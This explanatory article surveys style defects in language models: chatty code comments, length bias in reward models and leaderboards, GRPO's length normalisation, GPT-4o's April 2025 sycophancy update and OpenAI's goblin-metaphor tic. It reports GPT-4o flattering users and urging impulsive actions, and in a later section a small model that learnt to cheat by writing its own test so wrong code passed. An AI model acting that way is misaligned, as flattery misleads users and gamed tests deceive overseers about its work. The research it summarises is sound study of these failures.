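# Style and verbosity defects in language models, and how conversational habits reach code comments

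## What style defects are and how a model learns a way of writing

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have recognisable writing habits. Their answers tend to be long, rely on stock phrases and include remarks about the answer itself. Similar habits seem to appear in the models' code comments, which are notes for people reading the code that the computer ignores. Many programmers suspect that the chatty style has carried over from conversation.

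Here is a short function, in the programming language Python, that works out a bill:

```python
def monthly_fee(price_in_cents, days_used):
    # The contract counts every month as 30 days, February included.
    fee = price_in_cents * days_used / 30
    # Round down: the contract forbids charging for part of a cent.
    return int(fee)
```

And here is the same function with comments of another sort:

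```python
def monthly_fee(price_in_cents, days_used):
    # Multiply the price by the days used and divide by 30
    # Changed the divisor from 31 to 30
    # You said the February totals looked wrong. I considered using the
    # real month length, but a fixed 30 is simpler, so let's go with that.
    fee = price_in_cents * days_used / 30
    return int(fee)
```

The two versions run identically. The first explains where the 30 comes from and why the result loses its fraction, which the next programmer couldn't learn from the arithmetic alone. The second opens with a *restating comment*, which says only what the line below it already shows. Next is a *change note*, which describes the edit just made rather than the current code. Someone who opens the file next year never saw the 31 and doesn't need to know about it. The rest is a *reasoning note*, a record of what the model was thinking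 or discussing while it wrote the code. It addresses a "you", but nearly everyone who reads the file will be someone else. The second version also leaves out the contract, so a later programmer might well "correct" the 30 to the real length of February.

### Style defects, verbosity and verbal tics

A *style defect* is a recurring way of writing that readers do not want and the task does not need, whether or not the content is correct. The three bad comments above could all be true. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of research and user complaints, also starts from the point that a correct answer can be tiresome to read.

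Style defects are separate from factual errors, but people who complain about machine prose often confuse the two. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 people from fields such as journalism, linguistics and AI research what makes a text "slop", the popular word for low-quality machine writing. Their answers covered false or biased content, style (repetition, verbosity, tone), and how much relevant information the text carried for its length. Three professional copy-editors then marked up news articles and short answers. In the articles, 64 to 80 percent of the passages that one editor highlighted overlapped with another's. But the editors agreed little better than chance on whether a whole text was slop. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for full agreement, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11. A second statistic, less sensitive to how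 rarely editors use a label, ranged only from 0.07 to 0.21. Counting particular features is therefore a better way to study style than asking people whether a text is bad overall.

*Verbosity* means using more words, or more lines of code, than the content needs. It is easiest to measure when the task sets a limit. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) gave 18 models 112 everyday writing tasks, each with a target word range, and scored the overshoot as the word count divided by the upper limit, minus one. A reply of 100 words against a limit of 50 scores 1, and any reply within the limit scores 0. A few very long replies can distort a model's average. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the worst length score, although its median reply was 28 percent under the limit. Three of its 1,120 replies accounted for most of that score, each running past 2,100 words when the prompt asked for 25 to 70.

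Programming tasks seldom come with a word limit, so researchers compare a model's code with a human solution. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, did this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects, and counted only the model solutions that passed the tests. For every model, more than 15 percent of those solutions were over one and a half times as long as the human one. Two language models, acting as judges, then sorted the causes of the extra length. They found wordy code in around 60 percent of the overlong solutions and "excessive documentation" in roughly 20 to 30 percent. That second category covers comments on obvious code and comments on what changed. Unwanted comments are thus one part of a wider bloat, and not the largest part. (The judges had instructions to treat the human solution as minimal and optimal,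 which is generous to the humans.)

A *verbal tic* is a word or construction that a model uses far more often than people do in the same kind of writing. The kind of writing matters because a technical text has to repeat its terms and, as Wu and colleagues point out, reassurance may be appropriate in reply to a personal disclosure. Tics also change over time. Roongta and colleagues found that the typical model now uses "delve", once a notorious sign of machine writing, no more often than people do. But the models averaged between 1.5 and 16.5 em dashes per thousand words, while none of four collections of human writing from before ChatGPT exceeded 0.041. Some of that gap may come from the age and typography of the collections, which include office emails and tweets.

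### What comments are for

Programmers settled much of what makes a comment useful long before language models wrote any. *PEP 8* (2001), the standard Python style guide by van Rossum, Warsaw and Coghlan, compares two comments on the line `x = x + 1`. "Increment x" is a distraction because anyone who knows Python can see that. "Compensate for border" is sometimes useful because it gives the purpose of the addition. Google's Python style guide says to "never describe the code" and to assume that the reader knows the language better than the writer does, though perhaps not what the writer is trying to do.

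The usual advice is that comments should explain why code does something, not what it does. However, *What to look for in a code review*, a page in Google's code review guide, allows comments that explain what the code does for complex algorithms and for regular expressions, a hard-to-read notation for matching text. Van Rossum and colleagues also want every public Python function to have a docstring, a description at the head of the function that tells other programmers how to use it. The *comment ratio*, which is comment lines divided by all lines counted, measures only the quantity of comments, so a file with a high ratio may still be very well commented.

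Reasoning notes are harder to place. According to the same Google page, comments mostly exist for information that the code cannot contain, "like the reasoning behind a decision". A reason like "The contract counts every month as 30 days" fits that advice because it holds for as long as the code does. A model that writes "I considered using the real month length" is also recording its reasoning, but that comment only describes a past event. Change notes have a similar problem, and programmers already have a better place for them in version control software, which stores each edit with a message describing it. Comments also need upkeep, and van Rossum and colleagues consider a comment that contradicts the code worse than none.

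### Where a model's style comes from

A model first goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. It picks up many ways of writing, good and bad. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), an essay on the habit of correcting oneself for emphasis ("this is not a tool, it is a partner"), attributes the habit partly to the advertising copy and motivational posts in that collection, but more to the later stages of training, which developers call post-training.

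The first of these is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), training a model to imitate example answers, some of them written by earlier models. According to *WildTrace* (2026), its purposes include teaching the desired format and style. The examples also teach things that nobody intended. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for such unintended lessons in Tülu 3, an open model whose makers published all its training data. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in that data, 85 percent of them in one set of programming exercises, and the finished model sometimes answers formally worded questions with code that nobody requested. It also sometimes gives literary answers to simple prompts, which the researchers traced to poor examples in the data. Those links are correlations, but the researchers tested the cause of another habit, contradicting true statements,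 by training models with varying numbers of the suspect examples. The habit weakened when they removed the examples.

Developers next collect *preference data* by showing raters two or more answers to the same request and asking which they like best. They use this data to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers. The reward model learns only which features tend to go with being liked, not why a rater liked an answer, so if raters lean towards longer answers, it gives higher scores for length itself.

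In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes this as the classic method and direct preference optimisation (DPO) as a popular shortcut, which skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the preference pairs. The preference stage can strongly affect a habit. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in the open model OLMo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement (agreeing with the user regardless of the merits) more than doubled after DPO and stayed elevated through the RL that followed. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that when a model trains repeatedly on its own output, its existing traits often grow stronger under DPO but rarely do under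 SFT.

The score in RL can also come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Comments don't change test results, so a reward based only on tests can affect them only if writing comments changes the code that follows. A commenting habit learnt in SFT could therefore survive RL. Murray and colleagues saw something like this with Tülu 3, which had learnt from its training examples to call a mathematics package that it couldn't run. The habit survived RL on mathematics problems even though it led to wrong answers.

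When developers publish a saved copy of the model from each of these stages, researchers can measure how much each stage contributes to a recognisable voice. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared four such copies of an OLMo model by having them continue short stories from *The New Yorker*. After pretraining alone, style varied from story to story about six times as much as in the human originals. The variation fell to about 0.85 of the human level after SFT and about half of it after DPO, then stayed there through RL. The style also moved further from the human writers' at SFT and again at DPO. In this model at least, post-training made the style much more uniform. The study cannot show which training examples or preferences caused the change, and the form of the prompt also changed between pretraining and SFT, which may explain part of the first drop.

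Two more influences act after training ends. The first is the *system prompt*, a set of instructions from the product's maker that the model reads before the user's request. It may set a tone or forbid a habit. The second is the text already in the session, including the user's messages, the model's own replies and any files it has opened. Neither changes the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. *Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction between learning from a prompt and fine-tuning. The session's text stops influencing the model once that text is gone. A *coding agent*, a model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop until a task is done, can accumulate a great deal of such text.

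### Four routes from conversation to comment

A conversational habit could reach a code comment in at least four ways. These are hypotheses, and the cases that follow test some of them more directly than others.

1. *Transfer* during training. A behaviour can spread from the situation in which it was trained to others in which it was not. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents one such spread, of creature metaphors from a single chat personality. If habits of explanation travel the same way, chatty comments should appear even in a fresh session with an empty file and a one-line request.

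2. Carry-over within a session. The model's next words depend on everything before them, so an exchange with the user can spill into the file. The telltale sign is a comment that mentions a request or a failed earlier attempt. Such comments should disappear when the same task arrives in a new session.

3. Reasoning text written into the output. Many models write *reasoning text* for themselves before they answer, usually hidden from the user. In models that write code, *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) found text that repeated the task, described the same plan again or circled between the same alternatives. A comment is the natural place in a source file for prose like that, because it cannot break the program. Nor is there a separate stage at which the model adds its comments: it produces them in the same pass as the code, as *Talking to Itself While Coding*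 (2026) notes.

4. Imitation of comments already in the file. Here the number and manner of new comments should follow those of the old ones. Up to a point this is good practice, since van Rossum and colleagues rank consistency within one module above consistency with their own guide. Imitation can explain how a habit persists in a project, but somebody or something had to write the first bad comment.

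The routes can feed each other. A change note carried over from a conversation becomes part of the file that the next session imitates, and nothing in the file shows how the note got there.

Comments that restate the code could also come from programming tutorials, which often comment every line because their readers are learners. A model trained on enough tutorials would write such comments even without training on conversations, so they are weak evidence that conversational habits have spread to code. Change notes are somewhat better evidence, though some programmers keep a log of edits at the top of their files. A comment that replies to a "you" who appears nowhere in the code is much harder to attribute to tutorials.

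## Raters who preferred longer answers, and GPT-4o's flattery update of April 2025

Excess length probably has the longest research record of any style defect, because length is easy to count. Raters' slight preference for longer answers can lead to a model that writes much longer ones, and researchers have measured most of the steps in between.

### From a slight preference to a longer answer

Developers usually train a reward model with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the scores of two answers into a probability. If answer A scores r_A and answer B scores r_B, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is

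$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50 percent chance that raters will prefer either one. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible. If raters picked the longer answer slightly more than half the time, the reward model can improve its fit by adding a little to the score for every extra word, regardless of content.

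Suppose length adds 0.2 to an answer's score for every 100 words. If two answers are equally good but one is 300 words longer, the longer one scores 0.6 higher. Sigmoid(0.6) is about 0.65, so the model predicts that the longer answer wins about 65 percent of the time. The shorter answer would have to gain 0.6 in some other respect to have an even chance of winning.

Even a 65 percent preference for longer answers can make a language model's answers steadily longer, because reinforcement learning (RL) pushes the model towards whatever raises the score. Adding 100 words raises the score by 0.2 every time, and is easier than finding a better argument or catching an error. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the model as it was before RL (the KL penalty), which slows the growth in length but doesn't remove the incentive to write more.

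In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from this kind of training came from longer answers. They used Llama-7B, a small model even then, and three sets of preference data. WebGPT contains answers to general questions, rated by humans. Stack takes technical questions from StackExchange and treats the answer with more upvotes as the better one. RLCD is a conversation dataset in which a model was instructed to write both the good and the bad answers. Lengths are in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes.

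| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the longer answer was the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average length before and after RL | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

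For the third row, they sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each band. On WebGPT the average score rose by 0.82 overall but only by 0.02 within bands, so almost all of the gain came from moving to longer answers. The within-band figure is somewhat unreliable because the lengths before and after training hardly overlapped. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, 15 percent of the gain was not due to length. The high figure for Stack may also be partly due to a cap on length, because the answers there were already close to it before RL began.

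Of the three datasets, WebGPT had labels that favoured long answers the least, yet its reward model's scores correlated most strongly with length (0.72, against 0.67 for RLCD and 0.55 for Stack). To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently each reward model judged each training pair. Confidence stayed near zero on most pairs, meaning that the model had learnt little from them. When a model was confident, whether right or wrong, it usually preferred the longer answer. Reward models seem to learn to favour length when they can't learn much else from the data.

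The last row of the table comes from an experiment in which the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting models won about as often as the normal ones. The judges were themselves language models, which may also prefer longer answers, but length alone didn't decide the results. On WebGPT, the length-only model averaged 118 tokens and won 56 percent of the time, whereas picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens and won only 48 percent. Training towards a length must have changed the answers in other ways too. The researchers guess that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the model filled the extra space with description.

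None of this work counted code comments. But a reward model that favors length would reward extra words inside a code block as well as in the explanation below it, so length bias may be one source of comments that restate the code. It explains change notes poorly, because a bias toward length gives a model no particular reason to mention what the code looked like before.

### Correcting leaderboards for length

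The same preference for longer answers distorts comparisons between finished models, and developers can exploit it deliberately. In AlpacaEval, a popular automatic benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo judged a model's answers to 805 instructions against a baseline model's answers. The baseline scores 50 percent against itself by definition. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that its win rate fell to 22.9 percent when it was prompted to be as concise as possible and rose to 64.3 percent when it was prompted to give as much detail as possible.

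They corrected for this by fitting a formula to the judge's choices:

$$P(\text{model beats baseline}) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(m + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + d\right)$$

Here m stands for the strength of the model, d for the difficulty of the instruction, and Δ for the difference in length between the two answers. Dividing Δ by s, the standard deviation of those differences, puts it on a common scale. The weight φ measures how much length sways the judge. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length counts for only slightly more than a large one. After fitting the formula, they set Δ to zero and recalculate the win rate to estimate how the model would have done if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

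This correction narrowed the range between the concise and the detailed prompt from 22.9–64.3 percent to 41.9–51.6 percent. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, gained 20 places. Open models that had gone through preference training lost the most, which fits the suspicion that their makers had been exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers. The corrected ranking also agreed better with people's votes on Chatbot Arena (a correlation of 0.98, up from 0.94), though that comparison covered only 38 models and the difference was not quite statistically significant.

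Even with the correction, length could still affect the score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) took a model trained to obey length requests and moved its length-controlled win rate between 23 and 29 percent just by changing the requested length. It also makes the more basic objection that, for many questions, nobody has defined the right length.

Chatbot Arena's voters also preferred longer answers. A user sends one prompt to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer, and a Bradley-Terry model converts the votes into a ranking. *Does style matter?* (2024), from LMSYS, which then ran the site, added four style features to the calculation: length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. It measured each feature as the difference between the two answers divided by their sum, so 20 extra tokens count far more when the answers are short. Length received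 a weight of 0.249, eight times that of the next feature, lists, at 0.031. When length was left out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

When the ranking controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The site, now a company named Arena, still uses this method, and Arena's *FAQ* gives style control as a reason for choosing Bradley-Terry, because extra features are easy to add to the model. The company published the code as *Arena-Rank* under its previous name, LMArena. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, however, the ranking for web search went back to ordinary Bradley-Terry in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there than in chat. In May 2026 the company added corrections for two more biases, found in votes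 collected partway through ordinary chats: voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. A ranking for agents, launched in June 2026, also uses behaviour such as file downloads and retries. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that also corrects for length and formatting, as well as for how long an answer takes to load.

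Arena has also tested emojis and tone as controls, with a language model labelling the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Adding these controls pushed down Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The Maverick version had already caused a dispute. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference".

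### Telling useful length from padding

Raters can have good reasons for choosing the longer answer, which may cover a case that the shorter one skips. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps can make an answer both longer and better. A correction that sets the difference in length to zero would then remove credit that the model had earned. Singhal and colleagues likewise accept that length may be a legitimate training goal when it brings more information, but they were concerned that little else had improved.

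Singhal and colleagues tested whether answers got worse when they removed the bias toward length from the preference data. They discarded pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer and the shorter answer won equally often. On Stack, the resulting model averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before RL, and judges preferred it to the normally trained model (257 tokens) 57 percent of the time, so much of the extra length there was evidently padding. On RLCD, the same treatment hardly weakened the link between length and score, and the resulting model beat the normal one only 44 percent of the time. Most of their other remedies shortened the answers but somewhat reduced reward or quality, and penalizing length directly often made training fail entirely.

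In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate five features of style: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery (which they call sycophancy) and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other so that both would carry the same side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 such pairs per feature. They then tested four reward models, and three commercial language models acting as judges, on the same pairs.

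The reward models scored the longer version higher about 60 percent of the time and the version with lists higher almost 90 percent of the time. Across all five features, their choices differed from those of the majority of human judges on 39.4 percent of pairs. The presence of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with human choices, so on the whole people slightly disliked what the reward models scored highly. People did like lists, though, and the reward models' choices differed from theirs on only about 15 percent of those pairs.

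This is stronger evidence than a leaderboard regression because both answers in a pair began as the same text. But the rewriting didn't change length alone. In the example the paper prints, the short answer says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version adds jogging, a figure of 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol. A reader could reasonably prefer the long version for its detail or dislike it for its stuffy wording.

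Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training data of their reward models. When only one of two answers contained a list, human annotators had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent. To counteract these preferences, they added new training pairs, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used a language model to add it to the rejected answer. The reward model then trained on examples in which the wordy or jargon-filled answer was always the rejected one.

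The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and their scores on a general test stayed about the same. Disagreement fell most for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points), but only 3.4 points for length. Disagreement over lists rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent, which isn't surprising, since the new examples taught the models to mark down lists even though people liked them. Disagreement over flattery also rose, from 40.6 to 44.4 percent. The method therefore requires someone to decide beforehand which features readers don't want, and whether they object to length depends on the question.

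### Longer answers without any raters

Models also write more after RL on mathematics problems, where the reward comes from checking the final answer rather than from raters. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, trained this way, produced longer and longer reasoning as training went on, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to think more carefully. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that part of the growth could come from a division in the training formula.

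The method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's own and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the answer's *advantage*. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. But the formula also divides by the length of the answer, so the push on each token is

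$$\frac{1}{\text{length}} \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

If two answers in a group of four are right (scored 1) and two are wrong (scored 0), the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so a right answer has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. The advantage is divided by the answer's length, so each token in a wrong answer gets −0.01 if the answer has 100 tokens but only −0.001 if it has 1,000. Training therefore suppresses short wrong answers more strongly than long ones, and the model's wrong answers tend to get longer. Among right answers, it favours short ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the extreme cases, in which training on wrong answers alone encourages longer output and training on right answers alone favours shorter output.

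Liu and colleagues removed both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation (which gives extra weight to very easy or very hard questions), and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". In practice, one can divide by a fixed number, such as the maximum length allowed, so that every token of a wrong answer gets the same penalty however long the answer is. Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on competition mathematics with each version. Under ordinary GRPO, answers kept growing even after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO prevented most of that growth and made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter, with similar accuracy. Because the experiment changed two terms at once, we can't tell exactly how much of the improvement came from the length term.

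The flaw was also older than GRPO. Five popular open-source implementations of PPO, an earlier RL method, divided by the length of the answer, though PPO's published formula does not. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every stretch of text has the same length and the division does no harm. One of the five is TRL, the library Singhal and colleagues used in 2023. If their version contained the same division, it may have contributed to the growth they measured, though it wouldn't explain why their reward models scored longer answers higher.

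Later work has mostly accepted the diagnosis. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, lists seven other methods that leave out the division. DAPO instead divides by the total length of all answers in the group, so every token in the group counts equally. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared several of these choices on a small Qwen3 model and identified GRPO as one of two methods that left wrong answers much longer than right ones. Some gap is to be expected under any method, because hard questions may also produce both long answers and wrong ones. By November 2026, the fix had appeared in teaching material. *What Broke & Why* (2026) says it stops a wrong answer from diluting "its own penalty by rambling".

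Something similar could happen with code. Comments don't raise a reward based on tests, but under ordinary GRPO a failing program with 200 extra tokens of comments would receive a smaller penalty per token than the same program without them. This is a guess, because Liu and colleagues trained only on mathematics.

### GPT-4o's flattery update

Preference training can reward flattery just as it can reward length. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

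The updated model flattered its users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem went well beyond style, because some of that content could do harm however it was worded.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short account published within days, attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. In the longer account, dated 2 May, OpenAI explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

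An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer loses 0.5 points on the main signal and gains 1 point on the thumbs signal. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs signal 0.2, flattery scores 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.2, and training discourages it. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the score is +0.1, and training encourages it. A developer who checked each signal separately would have found nothing new, because only the weights changed.

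OpenAI published no weights and no comparison of the update with and without the thumbs data. It calls its explanation an early assessment and gives the thumbs signal as one example of a change that may have contributed. People who say that "thumbs-up data made ChatGPT a flatterer" therefore claim more than the company did.

People may judge flattery differently when it is aimed at them. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, human judges chose the flattering version only about half the time, while the commercial language models chose it 75 to 85 percent of the time. But those people were reading praise for a stranger's opinion, whereas someone who presses thumbs-up in ChatGPT is rating an answer to their own message. The voters in Arena's data were also rating answers to their own messages, and they favoured a very positive tone, although a positive tone isn't necessarily flattery.

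The update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results. The A/B test was unlikely to detect the problem, because users' liking for agreeable answers was part of it. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the release process measured it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in its tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable test results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

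OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let problems of behaviour or personality block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early trial for users who want to give feedback before a release. Its first account of the update included a plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which users can't report by pressing a button seconds after reading an answer.

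## OpenAI's goblin metaphors, from a chat personality to the Codex coding tool

OpenAI never showed how much the thumbs data contributed to GPT-4o's flattery, but a year later it investigated another habit and published more of the evidence. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a post on the forum Hacker News, the user pants2 complained of three goblins in four messages, including "hiding exclusions like little goblins" and "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast".

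One such phrase is harmless and may even be charming, but repetition makes it a verbal tic. The tic is unusually easy to trace because hardly anyone else writes "legal goblins".

### Finding the reward

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI first checked how often ChatGPT used the word "goblin". Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company was looking into particular verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, so both words may still have been rare. At the time, the company didn't find the level especially alarming.

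GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise, and this time OpenAI broke the mentions down by personality. ChatGPT let users choose a manner for the chatbot, and one of the choices was Nerdy. Its system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", though the part that OpenAI published doesn't mention creatures. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives

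$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many goblins as the average response elsewhere.

OpenAI reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly. But the uneven spread doesn't by itself show that training was the cause. A prompt that asks for playfulness could be enough to produce goblin metaphors, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk about fantasy games more than most. The company suspected training because the habit seemed to grow from one release to the next.

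To check, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to go through models' outputs from RL. It compared how the reward signals had scored outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with either word higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit.

Comparing answers to the same task rules out the topic as an explanation, but the answers can differ in many other ways. Playful answers presumably mention goblins more often and also get a higher reward for playfulness, so answers with goblins could score higher even if the reward doesn't favour goblins themselves. The rewriting test in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* would come closer to separating the two effects, but OpenAI reports no similar test. The distinction may not matter much for the model's habits, because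 RL makes everything in a high-scoring answer more likely, including words that did not raise the score.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports a similar audit of another model, which was trained on moral dilemmas, and compares the model's style with its reward. Half of the style features that replicated were associated with the reward, and 82 percent of those shifted in the direction that earned higher scores. Bullet points, however, spread despite slightly lower scores. A reward associated with a habit is therefore a plausible cause of it, but some habits spread without being rewarded.

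Nobody outside OpenAI knows why the Nerdy reward favoured creatures. One commenter in a Hacker News thread reproduced by frontpage (2026) supposed that the scores came from another language model, which "just pushes the issue down one layer". Vaughan, in *The Goblin Incident*, a blog post for Codex users, blames human raters who over-rewarded fantasy creatures. OpenAI doesn't mention raters and says only that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards" to creature metaphors.

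### From the Nerdy prompt to other conversations

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions came in answers without it. OpenAI therefore tracked the rate of mentions during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose together, by nearly the same proportion. To use invented numbers, if the rate with the prompt quadrupled from 1 in 100 answers to 4 in 100, the rate without it might also have quadrupled, from a much lower 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000.

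There is a simple way for this to happen. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and the word's probability is proportional to *e* raised to that score. Suppose training adds the same amount *c* to the score of "goblin" in every context. Wherever the word is rare, its probability then grows by nearly the same factor:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}} \approx e^{c}$$

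With *c* = 1.4, the factor is about four with or without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI doesn't offer a mechanism, but one guess is that the prompt sets the starting level and training raises all the levels together. That would fit a proportional rise better than a rise by the same absolute amount.

OpenAI published no control run without the Nerdy reward, so some other change in the same training could have raised both rates. The company says only that the evidence, taken together, "suggests" transfer.

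Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran controlled experiments on two small open models. They had a model answer 10,000 ordinary requests with instructions to include a goblin every time, and kept the answers that complied. They then used SFT to teach the habit under one fixed system prompt and tested it under others. When the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit barely spread to other prompts, and the rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher under the training prompt than under the others.

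Earlier training made a large difference. The table shows the percentage of answers with a goblin, depending on what training the model had received.

| Goblin training received | Under the persona prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With a persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| First with no system prompt, then with the persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

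Persona training on a fresh model left the rate on the other prompts at 0.4 percent. The same training raised that rate from 46.4 to 68.0 percent in a model that had already learnt the habit without a system prompt.

Zhao and colleagues explain this with a default persona, the ordinary helpful assistant, which all the other personas share. Training in a context close to the default changes this shared part, so the behaviour appears everywhere, while training in a more distant context mostly changes what is specific to that context. They tested this on 120 fine-tuned models, using four behaviours and 15 training prompts. The further a prompt's internal representation was from the default before training, the more the behaviour stayed confined to that prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

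If the same holds for OpenAI's models, a goblin habit that was already general in GPT-5.1 would have made the effects of later Nerdy training more likely to spread beyond that personality. But the goblin experiments used SFT on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and every training example contained a goblin. OpenAI's models learnt through RL, and the responses it rewarded only sometimes contained one. The paper's one RL experiment trained a small model on programming problems under a prompt describing an expert Python programmer. The model learnt to cheat by defining its own test so that wrong answers passed. It did so 49.8 percent of the time under that prompt and between 41.8 and 54.7 percent under three others, including one that forbade it.

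### The loop through reused outputs

Transfer can happen within a single training run. OpenAI also described a slower process that can carry a tic from one model to the next:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive tic.
3. The tic becomes more common in the answers that the model produces during RL, which developers call rollouts.
4. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for SFT.
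5. The model becomes still more likely to produce the tic.

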